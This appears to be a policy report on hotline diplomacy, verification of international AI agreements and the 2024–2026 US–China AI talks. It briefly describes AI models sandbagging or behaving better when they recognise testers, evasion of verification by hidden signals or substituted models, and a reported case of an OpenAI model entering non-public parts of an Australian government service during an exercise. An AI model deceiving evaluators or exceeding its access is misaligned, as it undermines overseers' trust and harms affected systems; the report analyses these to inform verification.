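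During the next big Arab–Israeli war, in October 1973, Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. A day later he sent a much more dangerous message through his ambassador, warning that Soviet troops might intervene alone, and Washington raised the alert level of its forces around the world. His choice of channel was therefore a poor guide to how serious he was.

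### A false account over Afghanistan

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979, and on 27 December they killed its leader, Hafizullah Amin. Two days later Jimmy Carter sent Brezhnev a hotline message calling the invasion a threat to peace and rejecting the claim that Afghanistan had asked for the troops. In a reply sent the same day, which the Wilson Center has published as *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979), Brezhnev insisted that the Afghan government had repeatedly asked for troops for almost two years, most recently on 26 December. He promised to withdraw them once the reasons for the request no longer existed.

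Afghan leaders had asked for Soviet troops several times that year, but Soviet forces killed Amin. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Soviet records that became available in the 1990s show that Moscow feared he was about to side with the Americans. The hotline guaranteed that the reply came from the Soviet leadership, and the Politburo had approved its wording, but the account it gave was false.

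Carter did not believe the reply. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024), a study of the Carter–Brezhnev messages, reports that he wrote in the margin that the leaders who had "requested" the troops "were assassinated". He later called the reply false on television. It could not reassure him because he already knew about Amin's death from other sources. If the Soviet Union had kept the killing secret for a month, the message might have been much more persuasive.

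### Routine messages and a warning about an election

Leaders use the hotline so rarely that it is hard to tell what an ordinary message looks like. Lower-level channels carry more routine messages. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed day and night. Miller notes that they became the channel for all the notices that arms control agreements require, including warnings of missile launches. The notices reveal little about either side's aims, but the staff learn what normal traffic looks like and can tell when an expected message doesn't arrive.

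In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents as well. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering. Russia confirmed receipt the next day, which showed that the channel worked, but replied only after the vote, when it denied the accusation. Russia could easily have issued that denial whether or not it was true. The warning may still have been worth sending, because Russia could not later say that it had misunderstood the American position.

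### Unanswered calls to China

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their defence ministries in 2008. American officials have often found these lines useless when they most wanted them. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing did not respond when Bill Clinton tried to get in touch. After the collision near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials kept the Americans waiting for more than 12 hours, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

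In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and China refused a call between the two defence ministers. *China rejects US call for phone talks* (Mo, 2023) quotes the Chinese defence ministry's explanation that shooting down what it called a civilian airship had not created the "due atmosphere" for a conversation. Because China announced its refusal openly, Washington knew that its request had arrived and that Beijing was angry, but it learned little about what China planned to do next.

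### Why China is wary of crisis lines

The main Chinese objection is that hotlines encourage the behaviour that causes crises. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, says Chinese leaders fear that a reliable line would embolden American forces, especially those that carry out surveillance close to China. Breaking Defense reported that Mike Studeman, an American admiral, described the same belief. In this view, Americans treat the hotline as a safety net and would be more careful without one.

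The argument is coherent, since people sometimes take more risks when they expect help if things go wrong. But if it were right, American forces would be more cautious when China doesn't answer, and there is little sign of that. The Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021) describes China as reluctant to use the defence line, yet in 2019 the US Navy carried out nine operations challenging maritime claims in the South China Sea, the most since 2015. A reliable line might have led to even more operations, but nobody has shown that it would.

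Chinese leaders may also think that discussing the safety of American patrols would imply that they were acceptable. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that Chinese military doctrine advises using unavoidable crises for political gain, so picking up the phone early could look like giving in. The Atlantic Council mentions a different worry, that a weaker power may reveal its vulnerabilities.

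These objections fit a wider Chinese view of crisis management. In Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, Hsiao discusses two Chinese scholars who regard the missile tests near Taiwan in 1995–96 as a success because they made Washington more cautious. One of them, Zhang Tuosheng, calls the aim "fighting without breaking", which means pressing an advantage without starting a war. A government that uses danger to influence its rival has a reason to leave it worried for a while. Redden and Saunders's argument about deliberate risk-taking at sea supports the same conclusion.

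Silence on a hotline is not always strategic. Chinese officers often need political approval to speak to Americans, and the usual procedure has separate steps for giving notice, agreeing to talk, setting a time and talking, with a 48-hour window for a response. An American scholar quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* thinks officers also avoid passing bad news to their superiors.

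China does use hotlines that suit it. Its officers on the disputed border with India can reach their counterparts immediately over at least six local hotlines, and Beijing has agreed to one with Vietnam's navy. According to the International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), Beijing feared an American attack in autumn 2020, and messages through defence channels helped to calm it. Some Chinese scholars also want more lines with the United States, including one between coast guards. China is therefore wary mostly of lines that it thinks would help American forces operate near its coast.

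### What makes a line usable

A hotline call must reach someone with the authority to answer. Before the balloon incident, Chinese state media had complained that the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, when China had offered its defence minister. The San Juan Daily Star reported that Beijing considered this a breach of protocol. But Austin had a reason to want someone more powerful. The Jamestown Foundation notes that a later defence minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the commission and had no real decision-making power. Officials of equal rank on a hotline may therefore have very unequal authority.

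Regular tests keep the equipment working and the operators alert. Staff have tested the Moscow line every hour since 1963, according to Maranzani, a writer for the History channel's website. Agreeing in advance when to use a hotline also helps, because officials then don't have to debate whether a call would look weak. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow listed some of the accidents and military activities for which they would use the hotline. By contrast, when North Korea challenged the South's sea boundaries in December 1973, American officials debated at length whether to recommend using the line between the two Koreas.

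Frequent small messages make an urgent one seem less strange. American and Russian officers whose aircraft operated over Syria reportedly spoke as often as 10 or 12 times a day. However, a line reserved for leaders can lose its value through routine use. When Carter sent a message about arms talks over the hotline in March 1977, the Soviet leadership was alarmed, answered through ordinary diplomatic channels and privately asked him not to do it again. It seems best to put daily traffic on a working-level line and keep the leaders' line for emergencies.

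A duty to reply makes silence more informative. Krepon, McCoy and Rudolph (1993), in *A Handbook of Confidence-Building Measures for Regional Security*, stress that European agreements gave rivals a right to ask questions and expect answers. Russia ignored such an obligation when it would not explain its buildup near Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22.

### What a receiver may infer

An answered call shows that the line works and that the other side sees some advantage in talking, whether to avoid an accident, gain time or make a threat. The receiver should give most weight to claims it can check, as Moscow did with the American carriers. If a rival says it fired a missile by accident, for example, the receiver could ask it to let observers watch the remaining launchers stand down. A rival that had fired on purpose would find it harder to agree to this than to apologise.

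Silence is more ambiguous. The Jamestown Foundation is too confident in concluding that when Beijing doesn't respond, its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. The same study quotes a Chinese scholar who says China refuses calls to show resolve and exert pressure. In December 1980 Brezhnev left a message from Carter unanswered for the first time. Carter was warning him against invading Poland, so an American official could have taken the silence as a sign that an invasion was coming, but Soviet troops did not invade. Simon and Simon think Brezhnev ignored the message mainly because Carter had just lost the presidential election.

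An unanswered hotline call is a stronger warning when the rival normally answers. To use invented figures, suppose an American officer thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival is preparing an attack. If the rival ignores 50% of calls when it is merely angry and 60% when it is preparing to attack, an unanswered call raises the officer's estimate only to about 6%. If the rival instead ignores 2% of calls in peacetime and 30% before an attack, an unanswered call raises the estimate to about 44%.

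If nobody has tested a line, silence could come from a broken cable, an empty office, a clerk without permission to speak or a deliberate refusal. A government that gets no answer has no record to help it tell these apart, and it should not plan for a crisis on the assumption that the line will work. Two scholars at China's National Defense University, writing about such agreements, said that early proposals were more about a country's image than about solving problems. A government that wanted only the publicity could sign the agreement and put off the tests.

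A suspicious government may refuse a test in good faith because it fears that even a harmless exchange will become a habit it can't control. But an honest government could usually answer a monthly message easily, so repeated refusals should lower the other side's confidence that the line will be useful. The same test would suit the line for AI incidents that American officials said in September 2026 they planned to set up with China. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses that announcement.

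## Which AI activities could a rival check?

A government would want to check any warning it received over an AI incident line, and would want to check promises about AI even more. Today it could find most of the very large data centres in another country and roughly estimate how many AI chips they hold. It couldn't reliably tell what those chips were computing, how capable the country's unreleased models were, or whether somebody had copied a model elsewhere.

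In July 2026, staff from the main AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing the development of AI that automates AI research. The signatories said these tools did not yet exist (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but they did not ask any company to slow down in the meantime (Fortune, 2026).

### Why software is harder to count than missiles

An inspector who watched a company delete an AI model would learn nothing about other copies. A missile sits in one place and takes a factory to copy, but an AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive.

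A rival would also find it hard to tell what the hardware is being used for. A medium-range missile has few peaceful uses, but the same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

Most proposals therefore start from the chips, which are physical objects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, that the models involved have the properties their owner claims, that known data centres do no unreported work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A rival that cheats will exploit the task inspectors do worst, so doing the other three well may achieve little.

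The main methods under discussion in 2025 and 2026 are at very different stages:

| Method | What it would detect | How a government might evade it | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and their rough size | Smaller or disguised buildings | In use |
| Chip registry | Chips that go missing or change hands | Holding back older chips, or diverting new ones in transit | Researchers make estimates from public records |
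| Meters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | Tampering, or using chips without meters | Basic counters exist, secure ones do not |
| Network taps and re-running | Work that differs from the owner's account | Bypassing the taps, or using undeclared chips | Small pilots |
| Permanent inspectors | Forbidden work at declared sites | Working at an undeclared site | Draft treaty text |
| Outside testing | Dangerous abilities in the model tested | Submitting a different model | In use with some companies' consent |
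| Whistleblowers and interviews | Potentially any breach | A small project with loyal staff | Easy to set up, with uncertain results |

### Large data centres and their power use

Outsiders can learn a lot about a data centre without permission. In *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a data centre Huawei owns in Inner Mongolia held computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its analysts judged that one building had opened, based partly on coloured smears in satellite pictures, which moving fan blades cause, and on cars parked in front. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that they also look for backup generators and for the substation that supplies the power, which in China often stands inside its own building.

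A rival can learn much less from the pictures about what is inside. To estimate the computing power there, Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' capacity by about 76%, a reported figure for how full the area's server racks were. If the true figure were 50%, the site would hold the equivalent of about 53,000 H100s. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. The site has about 170 megawatts of power for computing, enough for roughly twice as many H100s as the estimate, but Huawei's chips do less work for the same electricity. A rival that knew the power supply but guessed the wrong chip could misjudge the site's computing power by a factor of two.

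Even so, an estimate like this is better than relying on what the owner discloses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concluded that company publications are not a sufficient guide to how data centres are developing.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. They cite an automatic classifier that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four sites is a small sample, but the result has a physical explanation. A site of 10,000 chips needs cooling towers that look odd on such a small building, while 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air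 conditioning.

Electricity records could help if the local utility cooperated, although a rival government could order it not to. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site at the upper end of that range would be bigger than the Huawei site.

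### Chip stocks

Another approach is to count AI chips and trace who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could reduce the unexplained chips to around a million, which would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is loose, since a million chips could fill about ten sites the size of Huawei's.

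New chips are easier to follow than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors could in principle record every chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. Researchers already use customs and production data to estimate where chips end up, as in the imports database that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes.

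At a declared site, inspectors could compare the chips' serial numbers with a register. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also suggest comparing the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should need, because a surplus might mean there are more chips in another room.

### Training runs

A rival that knows a site has 50,000 chips cannot tell from that number whether they are training a forbidden model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software that also uses data on network traffic and how heavily each chip is used has identified training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who was trying to disguise the work.

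Even software that classifies jobs correctly 95% of the time might not be accurate enough to support an accusation. Suppose 1,000 large jobs run in a year, 50 of them are forbidden training, and the software is equally accurate on both kinds. It would flag about 48 forbidden jobs and about 48 permitted ones. A government that treated every alarm as a breach would be wrong about half the time.

Chips could record their own activity. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the calculations it performs, but Ansari thinks they would be easy to manipulate, since Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes adding a separate processor that would monitor an AI chip and support claims about its activity, starting with how much computing went into a model. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take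 between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. A treaty that depended on them might have to wait until the early 2030s.

If American engineers designed the meter, Beijing would also want to know that it contained no secret switch. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that examining the whole structure of a finished advanced chip would destroy it. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices built from simpler parts that both sides can inspect. Engineers can add these devices to existing data centres.

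*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design of this kind. Devices called network taps copy the data that pass between the machines. The owner keeps these records, and the inspectors receive only a short code calculated from each one. If the owner later altered a record, its code would no longer match. Inspectors then choose some records at random, which the owner must enter into a sealed computer system. The system repeats the work and reports whether it matches what the owner declared.

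Random checks can be powerful because a large project involves many separate jobs. If inspectors repeat one job in 10,000, chosen at random, and a secret training project needs 30,000 jobs, there is a 95% chance that they pick at least one of them. The cheat can't know in advance which jobs the inspectors will choose.

This check depends on the taps recording everything and on the sealed system recognising a false record. A faulty part could also cause a mismatch. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, since otherwise a side that cheated could blame every one on a malfunction.

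Network taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site, according to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Tapping the connections between machines inside would be harder because they carry far more data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device at the boundary that would also remove hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data. It estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

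Two companies have begun trials. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing is fitting its devices to two servers with eight chips each, and a government-funded institute will try to defeat them and publish the results even if they are embarrassing. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* acknowledges that the technology is not ready for a treaty and that nobody has solved how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

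There are also small practical problems. For example, inspectors may want to wipe a machine's memory so that no hidden work survives, but Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimated that this would take about 24 hours for one of Nvidia's newer systems, mostly because disks are slow.

If such devices fail, a treaty could rely on inspectors and shutdowns instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which inspectors would continuously check how declared sites use their chips, and owners would have to switch off chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. This would probably work at the declared sites, but a government would accept it only if it saw AI as a greater threat than the inspectors.

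### Model capabilities, internal models and copied weights

A rival can test any model a company sells to the public, and can examine the model on its own machines if the company publishes the weights. But Baker and colleagues warn that checking public products would not uncover secret uses, such as a large hacking operation, and that a dishonest company might recognise the testers and show them better behaviour.

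Outside testers can see more if a company cooperates. The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release by agreement with their developers. Its results apply to the model it received, which may not be the company's strongest. A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A rival would trust the results even less if the testers were its opponent's officials. The outside audits that some American state laws will require have the same limitation, since Beijing has no special reason to believe American regulators.

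Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to check. Amodo suggests that network taps and re-running computations could one day show that the model doing a company's internal research has passed agreed tests, at least on the chips the inspectors can see. Until then, a rival would have to rely on spies or on staff who speak out. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they work less well for projects that involve few people. Smaller germ weapons programmes, for example, might never have come to light.

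Copied weights may be impossible to trace. Baker and colleagues think that secure chips and network taps might eventually keep a model encrypted and record each use, but these safeguards would have to be in place before anyone copied it. Most verification proposals ignore small amounts of computing, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users, so a stolen model could run unnoticed on a modest number of chips. Baker and colleagues concede that a powerful model may not need to run on a large scale to be dangerous.

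### Human control of a weapon

A drone that waits for a person's approval before it fires can look identical to one that doesn't. Inspectors could read the software, but an army could replace it an hour after they left. Inspectors could also watch an exercise in which an officer approved every shot, but this would show only that approval was possible, not that the weapon required it. A weapon might also be built to act alone only when jamming cuts its radio link, and inspectors would be least likely to be present then.

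Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a very limited extent today, and still only to a limited extent after five years of serious effort, but they think the same effort could make rules on computing in data centres verifiable. Data centres stay in one place, while armies move their weapons around and guard the details closely. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) had already looked for ways to check compliance with AI arms control.

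### Openness that exposes secrets or targets

The checks that would reassure a rival most can also help it steal or attack. An inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, or find a way to copy one. A register of every large cluster of chips would give saboteurs a list of targets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security tradeoff, and advise governments not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing it.

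Governments give up least by declaring their very large sites, since satellites have already found most of them, but a rival also learns little from those declarations. A rival would benefit most from declarations of small clusters and secret models, which are the ones governments would be most reluctant to make.

Technology may ease the conflict by letting a rival learn the answer to one question and nothing else. Lawfare describes a demonstration of this by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. It argues that people remember whatever they see, whereas both sides can read a piece of code in advance and confirm that it will pass on only the agreed result. Even so, somebody has to trust the machine that runs the code. Cankaya's design would treat any chip that the other side could have tampered with as untrusted, and have several machines repeat each calculation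 so that the two sides could compare the answers. Harack and colleagues would go further and have the rivals jointly build a neutral data centre for the purpose.

Better protection for secrets would also make a refusal more informative. In the earlier example, a refusal lowered the receiver's confidence only from 60% to 40%. If an inspection exposed no secrets, perhaps 90% of complying governments would accept it, up from 60%, and a refusal would lower the receiver's confidence to about 14%.

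### Visiting 2 sites out of 20

Suppose a country declares 20 data centres and is breaking an agreement at one of them. Inspectors who visit two at random, and always recognise a breach when they see one, have a 10% chance of finding it. Over five independent rounds of inspection, the chance that they find it at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. They would need 29 rounds to reach 95%.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites will never find a breach at an undeclared one, however many rounds they make. Suppose a government starts with a 60% belief that its rival is complying, a 20% belief that the rival is cheating at one declared site, and a 20% belief that it has a hidden site instead. After five rounds that find nothing, the government should be only about 65% confident that the rival is complying. Its estimate for a hidden site should rise slightly, to 22%, because cheating at a declared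 site has become less likely.

Even if inspectors checked every declared site perfectly and found nothing, the government should be no more than 75% confident that its rival is complying. A minister who heard "100 inspections, no violations" might well feel surer than that, so even an honest report could give false reassurance. The remaining doubt is about hidden sites, and only other methods, such as tracing chips and encouraging whistleblowers, can reduce it. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, proposes a new international inspectorate that would put this kind of monitoring first, using electricity and chip export data, with further checks as a second layer. It also warns that inspection rules for AI would need continual revision because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the 1997 rules for chemical weapons still largely work.

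### What became of the proposals of 2021–2024

Early proposals for AI were more modest. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also proposed marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas, and promising that people would control nuclear launches. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024. The incidents agreement, which most closely resembles the measures with the best record, remains a proposal.

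In 2023 OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop whose participants included staff from Anthropic and Microsoft. In the proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) recommended crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and joint exercises in which testers try to make models misbehave. They also recommended labels that show where AI-generated content came from, shared tests, and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's risks and limits. They argued that companies could share safety research while keeping work on performance secret. That argument is partly right, but a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them, so Harack and colleagues want governments to keep some tests secret.

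System cards have become common among the leading companies. The workshop deserves little credit for this, since OpenAI had already published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. A company chooses what to put in its system card, though outsiders can check some of the claims once the model is on sale. Some companies have also adopted content labels and outside testing. Hotlines and incident sharing between rival governments have moved more slowly. For example, the American hotline with China is still only planned.

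Puscas's two studies, for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, approached the subject through governments but did not produce an agreement.

Harack and colleagues note that confidence-building measures are useful where rivals have not agreed on a system of checks, and that they are not meant to be verifiable. It would therefore be unfair to judge these early proposals by whether they could catch a cheat. A working incident line could prevent a retaliation that neither side wanted. But a company or government with a secret programme could easily have adopted the measures in place so far.

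## What do the US–China AI talks reveal so far?

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and their second in September 2026. They have since agreed to keep meeting and to open an incident channel, and the US Treasury secretary has reported a pledge to keep people in charge of military AI. The two governments have published very little about any of this, and their accounts don't always match.

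### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the first talks when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials held them in Geneva the following May. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The affirmation meant a little more than a routine statement, because six months earlier an American official had publicly asked China to match similar declarations by the United States, Britain and France. But it did not cover the systems that inform the decision. A president with six minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would formally be in control,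 but might in practice have little choice except to believe the warning.

No more official AI talks took place for 28 months. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to restart them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Just before the talks resumed, Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the gap remarkable given how fast AI had developed and how many incidents had involved the most advanced systems (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

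In early September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the lead. But China's commerce ministry described the meeting as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade officials meet often, so this gives AI a regular place on their agenda, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

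Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly and colleagues noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House published a fact sheet late that night, and China released its own list of outcomes the next day. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI and an incident channel. China's list also included a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

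Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug, while AI chips and export controls remained in dispute. The news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. China's published accounts of the meeting do not mention guardrails.

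The next round of the dialogue was due in November. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later neither government had announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November Gilad Abiri's article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), or "What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?", still described the round as due that month. It proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

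It remains unclear whether officials held the round, perhaps alongside the summit, or delayed it. A delay of a few weeks would mean little after a gap of 28 months. Attendance wouldn't mean much either, because a government that only wanted to look cooperative would also have attended. A result, such as an agreed list of incidents to report, would be more useful evidence.

### Two accounts of one agreement

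The September texts are the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) on the American side and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) on the Chinese side. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American wording on AI.

| | White House | Chinese government |
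|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

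The sentences are so alike that officials probably worked from a common draft. This is reasonable evidence that both governments agreed to the dialogue and the channel, and that neither added them afterwards to please its own public. But a promise to exchange views demands little, since a government could keep it by sending a delegation to read a prepared statement twice a year.

The difference in name may be harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its new term for AI in general. But it could matter if the two sides disagreed about which events the channel covers. If criminals used a small, freely available model to shut down hospitals in both countries, that would be an AI incident, but an official who wanted to stay silent could argue that the channel did not cover it because no superintelligence was involved.

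The name is also a small test of how far to rely on an agreement that only one government reports. Washington announced in September that both leaders had adopted the new term. Two months later in Shenzhen, Xi still spoke of "artificial intelligence", according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026). The report uses "super intelligence" only in Trump's remarks. Perhaps Xi raised no objection in conversation and the Americans recorded this as agreement, but Beijing's public language did not change.

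### What is known about the incident channel

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. Before the summit, according to Stan, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. Little else is known about the channel.

| Question | What the governments have made public | What remains open |
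|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert? | "Serious" incidents | How serious, and who decides |
| Who staffs the channel? | Nothing | Which agencies answer, and whether they do so at night |
| How fast must an alert go out? | "Swiftly", in Bessent's description | Any deadline |
| What must the receiver do? | Nothing | Whether it must reply, share data or delay retaliation |
| What if a government fails to report? | Nothing | Whether there is any consequence |

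The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out the missing triggers in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and EconoTimes found them still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes also relayed Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a government could mistake a technical event for an attack without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond.

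A real case shows how hard it would be to set the threshold for notifying the other government. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The model had crossed a border without permission, but it did no obvious harm to China. Washington might have said nothing under a rule about threats to national security, but it would probably have had to notify Beijing under a rule about models that escape control. It would also have needed OpenAI to report the incident first, since the government was not running the exercise.

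Vague triggers also make the channel less informative. Suppose Beijing is 60% confident that Washington honestly reports dangerous incidents, then learns from a newspaper that an American model escaped some months ago and checks whether Washington sent a warning. (These figures are again invented.) If the trigger is vague, perhaps 30% of honest governments would have reported the escape, because the rest would have decided that it didn't qualify, compared with 20% of dishonest ones. A missing report would then lower Beijing's confidence only to 57%, and a report would raise it only to 69%. If the trigger clearly covered the escape, perhaps 90% of honest governments would have reported it and still only 20% of dishonest ones. A missing report would then lower Beijing's confidence to 16%, and a report would raise it to 87%.

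American officials have publicly presented the channel as a way to volunteer warnings, but in a crisis a government may be more likely to need it to ask a question. If an AI agent that seemed to come from the United States were attacking a Chinese port, Beijing would want to ask whether the American government knew about the attack and get an answer within minutes or hours. An agreement that covers only warnings leaves the other side free to ignore such a question, as China has ignored American calls on other lines.

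Chinese and outside proposals for the channel differ over whether reporting should be compulsory. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, set out a Chinese proposal in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US–China AI dialogue discuss in November?"). Someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side told the account that the two governments had left specific questions to November because time had been short in September. The account wanted them to agree first on what counts as a major risk, then on which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should follow if one side failed to report. It argued that without reports the two countries would have no record of cases to show how the risks were changing.

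logogram, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, recommends a narrower arrangement that would be voluntary and impose no enforceable commitments. Staff would exchange technical information regularly, even when nothing was wrong. The channel would deal with shared dangers such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control, and governments would handle hostile acts attributed to a state elsewhere.

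A voluntary channel would be easier to agree on, but a government could stay silent without breaking any rule. An attacker could also report its attack as an accident, so it would be hard to keep hostile acts out of the channel. Compulsory reporting would make silence more informative, though neither government could easily punish the other for breaking the rule. A duty to answer questions might be a sensible compromise, because an honest government could fulfil it even when it had little to say.

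Reporting an AI incident also reveals more than announcing a missile test does. A frank report that a model had escaped its laboratory and broken into a bank would show roughly how capable the model was, and possibly where its developer's security was weak. Kyle Chan, a Brookings scholar cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that disclose nothing sensitive. This seems a realistic way to begin, although reports of the most serious incidents would reveal the most.

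### The pledge on military AI

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) contains three versions of the pledge, all from the same interview:

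- People should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These versions would have very different effects. Suppose an officer orders 500 drones to clear a 20-kilometre strip of coast, and each drone chooses its own targets. The order satisfies the third version, because a person launched the operation. The first version would require a person to take part in each of perhaps several hundred decisions to fire. If one drone destroyed one truck on its own initiative, an army could say the action was too small to count as "major".

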